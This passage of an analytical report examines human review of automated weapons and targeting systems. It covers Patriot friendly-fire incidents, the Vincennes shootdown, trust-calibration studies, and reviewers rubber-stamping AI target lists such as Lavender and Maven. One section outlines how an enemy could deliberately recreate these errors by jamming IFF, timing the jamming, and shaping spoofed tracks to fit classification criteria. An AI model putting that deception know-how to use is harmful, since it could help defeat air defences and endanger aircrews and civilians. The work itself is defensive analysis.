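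Training now includes incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong. In 2017, however, he reported that training was not substantially longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when crews faced unscripted situations they had not trained for. This suggests that crews would also struggle with deception, since an enemy will try to present them with something unfamiliar.

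Army evaluators also shared some of these concerns, concluding after the 2006 test that Patriot required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley reported in 2011 that the Pentagon's director of operational testing had reached the same conclusion after a later test.

Administrative rules may partly explain the slow progress. Hawley explained in a 2007 report that when a test revealed a hardware fault, the program's manager had to submit a plan to correct it. If the test instead revealed poor training, the evaluators could only notify the commands responsible, which did not have to respond.

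A later case involving another weapon suggests that the problem goes beyond Patriot. The crew of USS Gettysburg also didn't know about an IFF fault when they fired on two friendly jets in 2024. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators concluded that the commanding officer had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. That team was larger than the crew of a Patriot van, but it still did not prevent the mistake.

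### Which conditions an enemy could reproduce

An enemy could deliberately create several of the conditions that misled the Patriot crews. Jamming could block IFF replies from friendly aircraft and cut a battery's link to headquarters, as ZG710's faulty transponder and the missing communications equipment did in 2003. The enemy could wait to jam until aircraft were descending towards a known base, when their flight paths might match the criteria for a missile. Firing a few real missiles first would give the crew good reason to expect more and to keep the system in automatic mode.

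Spoofing a missile track would be difficult, because the false echoes would have to match the radar's signals and follow a believable path. The F/A-18 case shows only that the software could accept a missile track when there was no missile. An enemy trying to bring down a friendly aircraft this way would also have to place the false track near the aircraft, since the interceptor in 2003 hit the jet only after finding it with its own seeker. A false track elsewhere would probably just waste an interceptor.

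Some of the conditions would be hard for an enemy to cause, such as a hidden power failure in a particular aircraft or a tactical director forgetting which mode the batteries are in. But more false tracks would give directors more chances to make that mistake.

Some of the remedies for the accidents would do less against deception. During jamming, reliable IFF protects friendly aircraft only if their replies still get through, and it can't expose a false missile track, because a real missile wouldn't reply either. Tighter missile criteria would keep more friendly aircraft from being classified as missiles, but an enemy who learned the criteria could design a false track to fit them. A working link to headquarters would help more, if headquarters had information from a source the enemy had not also deceived.

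Iraq fired so few missiles in 2003 that a handful of spoofed tracks could have outnumbered the real ones. If the crews had also fired at ten spoofed tracks, 12 of their 21 engagements (57%) would have been wrong.

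## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled service to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus, which was climbing out of Bandar Abbas in Iran, for a fighter diving at their ship. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who accepted wrong identifications from a machine, the Vincennes crew had accurate data from their machine and misread it. American and international investigators called the shootdown an accident, and neither investigation found any attempt at deception.

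The Vincennes's Aegis combat system recorded its radar data and many of the operators' button presses on tape, so the Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare what was on the consoles with what people said. But the tapes don't show what the captain and his two senior officers had on their own displays. The main source for this section is Fogarty's report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), published with endorsements by his superiors.

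### An attack the crew expected

American warships were protecting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 Iraq mistakenly attacked and damaged USS Stark, and American commanders then received rules stressing that they need not wait to be shot at. In April 1988 Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas during a day of fighting with American ships. In June Iran moved F-14 fighters to the same airfield, which airliners also used. Intelligence reports then warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

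In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area challenged 150 contacts by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. Yet a single control centre in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July. Ships left most airliners alone, so crews learned that the aircraft they challenged were nearly always military.

### From take-off to impact

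Times below are in GMT and distances in nautical miles. The Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats at 06:43 and were still fighting when the missiles hit the airliner.

- 06:47: Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late. The cruiser's radar detected it at 47 miles, flying towards the ship, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy".
- 06:48: The crew checked the airline schedule and did not find the flight. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a Navy historian's account, blames the delay, a time-zone difference and the darkness of the control room.
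- 06:49: The ship began warning the aircraft by radio.
- 06:50: The identification supervisor saw a military IFF code and reported a possible F-14. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and equipment across the control room.
- 06:51: The ship told the task force commander that it would fire on an Iranian F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. He agreed, but ordered a warning first. An officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.
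- 06:52: The aircraft reached 20 miles. Rogers held fire because nobody had detected a fighter's radar emissions.
- 06:53: Another frigate, USS Sides, gave the last warning on the civil distress frequency when the aircraft was about 15 miles from the cruiser. Soon afterwards, Rogers began to hear that it was descending.
- 06:54: Rogers gave the order to fire five seconds into the minute. The missiles hit at a range of 8 miles and an altitude of 13,500 feet.

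When Rogers decided to fire, he had known about the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. Only 20 to 30 seconds had passed since the first report of a descent.

The radio warnings were a poor test of whether the aircraft was hostile. Those on the military frequency addressed an "Iranian fighter" and then an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who somehow heard them would have had no reason to answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the civil distress frequency. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, found that only one challenge identified the airliner by its code, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. This was probably the warning from Sides, which included the airliner's IFF code but came about a minute before the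 missiles hit.

ICAO's investigators found that the crew of the Vincennes had no way to listen to the pilot's conversations with controllers. They found the airline crew properly qualified and saw no sign that they were unfit to fly (ICAO (1989)). In a March 1989 resolution, reproduced in ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), the agency's council attributed the loss of the aircraft to "errors in identification".

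### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

| | Aegis record | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | 445 to 450 knots |
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760 (civil) | Mode II, code 1100 (military), and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its centre | Leaving its route for an attack position |

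The military code came from a real signal that the identification supervisor attached to the wrong aircraft. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas. Its symbol moved across his screen as it flew, but his IFF equipment stayed set to receive replies from the original distance until someone changed the range by hand. For almost 90 seconds, it was still set to receive replies from the airfield. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis itself never recorded the military code, Mode II, for the airliner.

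Other crew members had the right altitude. Their radio warnings gave it as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, all matching the tapes. Anyone who compared those warnings would have known the aircraft was climbing.

Aegis recorded the altitude of 7,800 feet as the wreckage fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The ship's own report that day gave it as the altitude before launch, and several people later remembered it that way. Their memories are therefore weak evidence of what they saw before the launch, though testimony from several people supports the claim that someone was reporting a descent before Rogers fired.

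The tactical information coordinator, who passed information about tracks over the ship's internal voice circuit, reported that the aircraft was descending 1,000 feet per mile. Fogarty suggested that he might have confused altitude with range, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. This is plausible because the range in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were both between 10 and 15 during the last few miles, so "twelve, eleven, ten" could have meant either. Mistaking miles for thousands of feet would produce exactly the rate of descent he reported, and he remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

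### Scenario fulfillment

A simple misreading of the altitude doesn't explain why nobody corrected the error. Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony. They proposed scenario fulfillment, in which someone already convinced of what is happening reads ambiguous or contrary data as confirmation. In their account, the coordinator became certain he was watching an F-14 attack and unconsciously distorted the altitude to fit that belief.

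The same expectation affected how the crew interpreted accurate information. The aircraft didn't answer the radio, which fitted an attacker but also a busy airline pilot. It emitted no detectable fighter radar, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. It sent a civil IFF code, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes did too. The crew even found it suspicious that the aircraft was slightly off the centre of the airway, because the airliners they had watched usually kept to the middle.

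Evidence like this should barely change anyone's mind. Suppose that 95% of attackers and 80% of airliners in the same position would ignore the radio. By the earlier rule for weighing evidence, silence then multiplies the odds that the aircraft is an attacker rather than an airliner by only about 1.2. Five independent clues of that strength would multiply the odds by only about 2.4. Rogers later listed more than a dozen reasons for firing, but two of the most persuasive, the military code and the descent, were false.

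The F-14 report spread because each person relied on the one before. An operator labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the identification to the task force commander, who had no usable live data link to check it. The commander's agreement gave permission to fire but added no evidence about the aircraft.

The false report that the aircraft was descending spread in a similar way. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in charge of the team tracking aircraft. The coordinator thought this officer was weak and began to take the lead himself, breaking into the voice circuit whenever he could. By the end he was shouting. The adviser's console showed the correct altitude, but he passed on the report without looking. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told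 investigators. Three other people supported the coordinator's account, although Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had all reached it independently.

The error spread beyond the ship when Crowe told reporters that the aircraft was diving, travelling at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

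Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified contact much as he treated an F-14. Fogarty himself thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on what Aegis showed. Crowe was defending the captain's decision, but he has a point, because correct data might have increased Rogers's doubts without resolving them.

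### Displays and track numbers

Later researchers have questioned whether scenario fulfillment is the best explanation. Ding's *Machine Failing* cites work that attributes the error to too much information and awkward displays instead. The large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its real-time altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a smaller readout, which did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to compare the number with an earlier one from memory.

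Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. Jaffe gave this account decades later, but the investigation supports his complaint. Fogarty recommended considering whether to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested adding the words "ascending" or "descending".

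Another explanation involves a change in the airliner's Aegis track number. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from the Sides. The computers reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. Cox states as fact that Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. If so, the answer correctly described the American jet, which was more than 100 miles away.

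Fogarty rejected a mix-up of track numbers because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have asked about the old number. His timeline also shows that an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The airliner was then flying at about 360 knots, so reading the wrong track could explain why some of the crew reported about 450. But the timeline doesn't record the question that Cox describes, and the explanation remains unproven.

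Ding traces both problems to the "waterfall" development process that he also blames for Patriot's faults. Jaffe says the Navy reviewed RCA's written requirements in one meeting of a few hours. Government auditors who did their interviews before the shootdown also criticized the sea trials, because crews could roughly predict the timing, direction and type of a test attack. Such tests could show whether a crew could hit an expected attacker, but they gave little evidence of whether it would recognize an airliner during a battle. This is good evidence that the design and testing were flawed, though it can't show that a better display would have changed Rogers's mind.

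### An aggressive ship and a calmer one

Some officers blamed Rogers. Cox writes that Rogers had lobbied for a more active role and that, after one of the gunboats fired near the cruiser's helicopter, he pursued them into Iranian waters against standing orders. The public version of Fogarty's report left out the crossing. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* describes an earlier encounter in which headquarters, on the advice of the officer then commanding Sides, ordered the cruiser to back away from an Iranian warship. Rogers gave a very different account in his book.

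Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides during the shootdown, later wrote that other officers called the cruiser "Robo Cruiser" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*). This evidence helps explain why the Vincennes was fighting beneath a civil airway, but not the false altitude. Rogers did, however, hold fire at 20 miles when his adviser wanted to shoot.

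The USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. Its crew also heard the plane identified as an F-14. The ship's captain, Carlson, aimed a missile-control radar at the plane, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react, and saw no response. According to Fogarty, Carlson judged the plane harmless because it would not pass close to his ship, emitted no fighter radar, resembled earlier traffic and would have had little ability to attack a ship even if it was an F-14. Two of his crew had recognized it as a regular airline flight and said they reported this, but the officer they named didn't remember hearing them.

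Cox writes that Carlson also concluded the aircraft was an airliner but didn't tell the Vincennes, because he assumed its more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture. The radar was better, but the crew had reached the wrong conclusion. The example of Sides shows that people could hear the F-14 label and still read the evidence correctly. The comparison isn't a fair test of the two captains, though, because the airliner wasn't flying towards Sides, which also wasn't fighting gunboats.

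Stress could have made all of these problems worse. The noise, the violent turn, the jammed gun and the shouting are well documented, but the medical team arrived after the hearings had closed and could only infer the crew's mental state during the incident. The explanations also overlap, because a display that doesn't show the altitude trend makes altitude easier to misread, and a crew expecting an attack is less likely to question the mistake.

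### Errors that people add

The calculation earlier in this report counted only machine errors that people miss. The Vincennes calls for a second term, for cases in which the machine is right and people make the result wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong result}) = p\,m + (1-p)\,c$$

Here $p$ is the machine's error rate, $m$ is the share of its errors that reviewers miss, and $c$ is the share of its correct results that reviewers change to wrong ones. Suppose the machine is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, leaving errors in 0.4% of cases. If reviewers also change 0.6% of the correct results to wrong ones, the total error rate is about 1%, roughly what it was without review.

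The formula fits the Vincennes only loosely, because Aegis did not identify types of aircraft. Its measurements were correct, but the crew misidentified the plane. Independent evidence against that identification included the airline schedule, which the crew misread, and Carlson's assessment on the Sides, which he kept to himself.

An enemy might induce such a mistake without deceiving a sensor. It could move fighters to a civil airport, leak a threat before a holiday and start a small fight under an airway, which could lead a crew to expect an attack and mistake an ordinary airliner for the attacker. Iran had moved its F-14s and sent out its gunboats, but nothing in the investigation suggests that it did so to endanger its own airliner. Although the method would be unreliable, as the calmer judgement on USS Sides shows, it requires no knowledge of the radar or its software.

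### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

Fogarty recommended studying how stress affects the crews of such ships. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also promised psychological testing for operators and changes to the Aegis displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy then began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS.

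Researchers in San Diego linked six consoles to imitate a ship's control room and recorded everything teams did as simulated aircraft approached. They varied the workload and how ambiguous the aircraft were. Hutchins and Kowalski described the method and the first results.

One product was a new display for the captain and the tactical action officer. It showed an aircraft's altitude over time, so they could see at a glance if it was climbing, and listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing. In experiments, pairs of officers performed better under stress with the display than without it.

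Other TADMUS researchers, including Marvin Cohen and Jared Freeman, trained officers to imagine that an infallible crystal ball had told them their assessment was wrong, and then to explain how that could be. Trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and considered more alternatives. This directly addresses scenario fulfillment, but it takes time, and Rogers had less than four minutes to decide while also directing a gun battle.

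Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained teams to pass on information before anyone asked for it, and to rely less on questions when they were busy. These teams did better than untrained ones. The method saves time when the information is right, but the coordinator on the Vincennes was volunteering information that his colleagues needed to question.

The programme's scenarios contained ambiguous aircraft but no live opponent who studied the crew and chose what to show them next, so the results are better evidence about preventing accidents than about resisting deception. Getting the training to crews was also hard. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, explain that smaller budgets, smaller crews and more time overseas had increased the need for training on board ships.

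## Trust built in peacetime and lost under attack

A crew learns how far to trust a machine mostly when no enemy is trying to deceive it. Exercises and routine watches may give the crew an accurate idea of how often the machine is wrong in those conditions. An attack can make the machine much less reliable within minutes, and the crew may go on trusting it as before. A crew that notices the change may distrust the machine long after it works properly again.

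### Matching trust to the machine

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, call a person's trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. In weapon review, a person who trusts the machine too much catches fewer of its errors, and one who trusts it too little vetoes correct decisions. They also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what the person does. An operator may rely on a machine they distrust because they have no time to do anything else.

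Trust can match a machine's average reliability and still be wrong during an attack. Lee and See describe trust as temporally specific if it follows changes in the machine's reliability from moment to moment, and functionally specific if it differs between the machine's functions. A Patriot crew in 2003 with functionally specific trust would have believed the label "ballistic missile" more readily than the label "anti-radiation missile", which had much less support.

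The Army's trust in Patriot was crude. Patriots shot down no friendly aircraft in the 1991 war, and the Army was pleased with the system and grew complacent. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in that war, caused by classification and identification problems. These accidental close calls were evidence about the machine's error rate that a count of friendly aircraft lost left out.

Giving crews a reliability figure, as Setter and colleagues recommend, may not solve this. In an experiment with an automatic target recognizer, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found that people who knew the system's false-alarm rate trusted it more than people who didn't, whether the rate was high or low. This suggests that just having a figure can raise trust, although it was reasonable to trust the high-rate and low-rate versions equally because they were equally reliable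 overall.

### 500 correct identifications, then an attack

Suppose an operator starts with no idea how accurate a new system is and considers every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(1,1). After $s$ correct identifications and $f$ wrong ones, the belief becomes Beta(1+s, 1+f), and its average is

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

After 500 correct identifications and no errors, the estimate of the machine's accuracy is 501/502, or 99.8%. An enemy then starts deceiving the machine, which gets 8 of the next 20 identifications wrong. The estimate falls only to 513/522, or 98.3%, although the machine has been right just 60% of the time since the attack began. At that rate, the estimate would fall to 90% only after about 66 errors in the 164 identifications since the attack began.

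The formula goes wrong because it treats all 520 identifications as samples of the same conditions. An operator who started a new count when the attack began would estimate 13/22, or 59%. But the enemy doesn't announce the attack, so the operator has to infer from the errors that conditions have changed.

The operator can do this by comparing two explanations after each result. Suppose that when the attack starts, they put the odds that conditions have changed at 1 to 1,000, and assume that a change would make the machine wrong half the time. In normal conditions it is wrong about 0.2% of the time. An error is then 250 times as likely if conditions have changed, and a correct identification is about half as likely. After $w$ wrong identifications and $r$ right ones,

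$$\text{odds of a change} \approx \frac{1}{1000} \times 250^{w} \times 0.5^{r}$$

If two of the first five identifications under attack are wrong, the probability that conditions have changed is 89%, and the operator's estimate of the machine's accuracy drops to about 56%. The simple count still gives 99.4% after the same five identifications.

An operator who reacts this fast will also raise more false alarms. If they had started with odds of 1 to 100, a single ordinary error in peacetime would have made them 71% sure that something had changed. The right starting odds depend on how likely an attack is, which they can't learn from the machine's record.

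### Errors the operator never hears about

Both calculations assume that the operator learns immediately whether each identification was right. If the operator doesn't learn of the errors, the 20 identifications under attack look like 20 more successes. The simple count stays at 99.8%. The more sophisticated operator becomes even surer that nothing is wrong, because the odds of a change fall from one in a thousand to about one in a billion.

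Reviewers can't adjust their trust in a machine after an error until they learn of it. If a crew learns the next day what it fired at, it will have made all 20 decisions with its old level of trust. How soon reviewers learn depends partly on the kind of error. People start asking questions when a friendly jet fails to return, but an analyst may never find out that a strike hit a decoy. Reviewers are therefore likely to keep trusting a machine that an enemy is deceiving with decoys.

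Without feedback, an error can last a long time. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. This was an accident, but a spoofed satellite-navigation signal could also lead a crew slowly off course while the display looked normal.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tested what happens when an aid gradually gets worse. People judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange squares, then saw an aid's answer and could change their own. For one group, the aid's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points, with 50 pictures at each step. For the other, it rose from 50% to 100%. The analysis covered 80 people recruited online.

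At 50%, the aid was no better than a coin toss, yet neither group's stated trust changed significantly. But in the group with the worsening aid, the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer fell by about 3 percentage points for each 10-point drop in accuracy. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, though the difference between the two groups' trends was. Holland and colleagues suspect that people had too little feedback to judge how well they were doing. The pictures were also very hard to judge, with colours split 51 to 49, so people had little independent evidence against the aid. A reviewer looking at a poor radar image may be in a similar position.

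An attack can also make the reviewer's own task harder, for example by cluttering the display. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that when a task gets harder, people may depend less on an aid because they see it make more errors, or depend on it more because they feel less able to judge for themselves, even when they would do better without it. A deception that produces plausible errors and a confusing display seems more likely to increase dependence.

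### How quickly trust falls after a visible failure

When people can see a failure, their trust drops much faster than it would if it depended only on the number of successes and failures. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) uses the same Beta distribution to describe a person's trust, but gives failures more weight than successes. According to *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), the model's predictions were typically off by about 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 39 people working with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. But the extra weight makes less difference after a long run of successes. If each failure counted as much as ten successes, the operator in the example would still estimate the machine's accuracy at 86%.

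In this model, a long record of success reduces the trust lost after each failure, but people may react in the opposite way. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) studied people watching a robot clear a table and found that they seemed to lose more trust after a failure if they had trusted the robot more beforehand. However, a wrong label on a radar track may be a less obvious failure than a dropped glass.

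*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tracked people's trust in a self-driving car before and after its first serious failure. Forty people each took three simulated motorway drives of about 15 minutes and could watch videos while the car drove. During the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The researchers asked participants eight times in each drive how much they trusted the system.

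After the first serious swerve, trust fell by an average of 31% in the group that experienced it early in the drive and 35% in the group that experienced it late. The difference was not statistically significant, so the extra minutes of good driving had no detectable effect on how far trust fell. But even the late group had seen less than an hour of automated driving, so the result is weak evidence about a crew with months of experience.

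Drivers also became more careful before anything had gone badly wrong. They spent 27% of the time looking at the video in heavy rain, with the car drifting slightly and part of their pay supposedly at stake, compared with 42% in good weather. They took manual control about 3.3 times per drive instead of 1.3. Crews may likewise check more carefully once they know a war has begun. But the rain and drifting were easy to notice, and an enemy will try to avoid giving such a warning.

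Lee and See report studies in which some people's trust changed a great deal as the automation got better or worse, while other people's hardly changed. In one experiment, people who scored high on a test of complacency towards automation caught 53% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low caught 19%. A commander who picked reviewers for their general suspicion of machines might therefore choose worse ones.

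### How trust recovers

In Ebinger's simulator, trust began to rise within seconds of the second swerve and eventually recovered fully. People's attention to the road rose and fell again without a measurable delay.

Other experiments found slower or incomplete recovery. In *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues temporarily lowered an aid's reliability. People who had been through the bad period still underestimated the aid after it returned to high reliability. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues used the coloured squares and found that trust fell even in a group whose aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability. In a second experiment, trust rose as an aid improved from a starting reliability of 70%.

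Lee and See suggest that one reason trust does not fully recover is that people who stop using an automatic controller and work by hand no longer see how well it would have done, so they have no evidence that it has improved. An aid that only identifies objects keeps its labels on the screen even if the operator ignores them, but the operator still has to find out whether those labels were right.

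Unlike Ebinger's drivers, who could see that the car had stopped swerving, an air-defence crew can't see whether an enemy has stopped spoofing. In the example, after 8 errors in 20 identifications, the operator would need to see 42 correct identifications in a row before the odds favoured normal conditions again. An operator who allowed for the possibility that the attack had ended would regain trust sooner, but the enemy could then resume the deception.

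### Whether distrust spreads to other equipment

A crew usually works with several automated systems, and an enemy may be able to fool only one of them. Ideally the crew would distrust that one and keep using the others. Lee and See cite two experiments, from 1992 and 1996, in which people ran simulated pasteurization plants with automatic controllers. A fault in one controller reduced trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently.

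Keller and Rice reported the opposite in 2010. In their simulated flight task, people steered while watching several gauges, each with its own automated aid. When one aid was unreliable, people treated a perfect aid beside it much as they treated the unreliable one. The tasks may explain the difference, since a plant operator works with a particular controller and sees what it does, while someone busy steering may not keep track of which aid raised which alarm. An air-defence crew in a raid is more like the person steering, and its displays often combine data from several sensors under a single label.

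Knowing what caused an error helps limit distrust. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and that people keep relying on a faulty system if they already know about the fault. A crew that knows its radar produces false tracks when a neighbouring battery is transmitting can discount those tracks and believe the rest. But a crew under attack has to act before anyone has diagnosed the deception, so it has no good way to tell which labels are still correct.

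### Rejecting correct warnings

An enemy can gain even from errors that the crew catches. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, review research showing that after a few conspicuous errors, people often hesitate to use an AI system on later tasks. If the crew becomes too suspicious, it will veto correct identifications after the deception has ended.

Suppose a crew normally vetoes 2% of correct missile identifications, and a series of obvious false tracks raises this to 20%. In a later raid of 50 real missiles, the crew would veto 10 correct identifications instead of 1, even if the machine identified every missile correctly. Hesitation alone can let a missile through when the crew has only seconds to respond. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings. Rumours that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect, so trust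 depends on what people hear as well as on what they see. An enemy might therefore reduce trust further by publicizing a friendly-fire loss to crews who weren't involved.

Hawley considers too little trust a real danger in a saturation attack, because operators who insist on supervising every step can be overwhelmed.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from an aid that was right 65% or 90% of the time. People with the 65% aid were more likely to reject correct advice, unless the display showed in detail how the aid had calculated its scores. Even with that detail, people with the 90% aid accepted more wrong advice, perhaps because they had stopped checking. The participants probably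 did better than operators would in combat, because they learned after every mission whether the advice had been right. The aid's errors were also visible in its calculations, whereas a machine given false data by a spoofed sensor can process it correctly and show no error.

Organizations can lose trust in the same way. After the two shootdowns of 2003, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its approval. The ban covered every Patriot unit and every kind of target, although the system's record against ballistic missiles had been good. This was reasonable at the time, because nobody yet fully understood what had gone wrong.

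Both shootdowns were accidents, but an enemy who could cause two like them might provoke the same response, and so disable much of an air defence without destroying a launcher. That would be a considerable success against a country with hundreds of missiles left. Similar restrictions were still in force 14 years later, so the organization took far longer to regain trust than the drivers in the simulator did. A narrower rule, such as requiring approval only for anti-radiation missiles, would have preserved more of the defence against ballistic missiles. But it would not have prevented the loss of the F/A-18, because that engagement began with a false ballistic-missile track.

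## Approving target lists produced by AI

People who approve targets for planned strikes run short of time when software proposes more targets than they can check. They rarely have a deadline like that of an air-defence crew facing an incoming missile, because most buildings will still be there the next day.

### How a target reaches the reviewer

The best-known American decision-support system is Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. The inputs include satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications. International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* explains that Maven classifies possible targets, ranks them and suggests weapons. Analysts, lawyers and commanders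 then review the results.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, an organization that records civilian casualties, follows one target through an AI-assisted targeting process. The case is fictional, but Airwars says armies already use the technology in it. An algorithm notices unusual truck traffic at a disused community centre, so the army tracks every phone that enters the area. One phone sends a text that software translates as "launching soon". The system matches the phone to a man named Christo. Another algorithm has scored his likelihood of belonging to the enemy at 7 out of 10, which is the threshold. An analyst who can't read the dialect has three minutes to review Christo's social media posts, contacts and movements. The analyst skips some of the evidence and confirms the score.

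Airwars wrote the story to show review failing, so it can't be used to estimate how often review fails. It does show that the analyst works from programs' conclusions (the translation, the match and the score) and that three minutes isn't long enough to check any of them against the original data. The commander then reads a report that the system generates from those conclusions.

An article in War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which the software's ranking of options determines which ones a commander sees.

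### Dividing the reviewers' hours by the targets

The average time for each target is easy to work out:

$$\text{time per target} = \frac{\text{reviewers} \times \text{hours each}}{\text{targets}}$$

Ten reviewers who each work eight hours can spend an average of 48 minutes on each target if the software nominates 100, but less than 5 minutes if it nominates 1,000.

Suppose a proper check takes 40 minutes, because the reviewer has to find a recent picture, search other databases and perhaps call someone who knows the area. Suppose also that 5% of nominations are wrong, that a proper check stops 80% of the wrong ones, and that the team approves whatever it has no time to check.

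| Nominations | Time for each | Share properly checked | Wrong nominations | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 minutes | 100% | 5 | 1 |
| 200 | 24 minutes | 60% | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 12% | 50 | 45 |

Ten times as many nominations lead to 45 times as many wrong approvals, even though neither the software nor the reviewers have become worse. Checking all 1,000 properly would take 84 reviewers. Without more reviewers, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% to get back to one wrong approval. The team could instead spend 4.8 minutes on each target, but that may only be long enough to reread what the software supplied.

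US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. War on the Rocks divides the day by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. This figure describes the pace of the campaign better than the time spent reviewing each target, because several teams can work at once and planners chose many of the targets beforehand. The number of reviewers and the hours they worked are not public.

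Palantir's claims suggest that review time per target fell. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, credited AI with more than doubling the number of strikes per day with significantly fewer analysts, according to International Business Times. If, for example, the number of targets doubles and the number of reviewers halves, each target gets a quarter of the review time. But some of the analysts who were no longer needed may have been collecting files rather than checking targets, in which case review time would have fallen by less.

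### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine's sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that a check of several hundred cases had found it wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, summarizes the main charge, which is that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for the machine early in the war.

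According to +972, reviewers spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. This check could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman, but not that it had wrongly marked a man as a militant.

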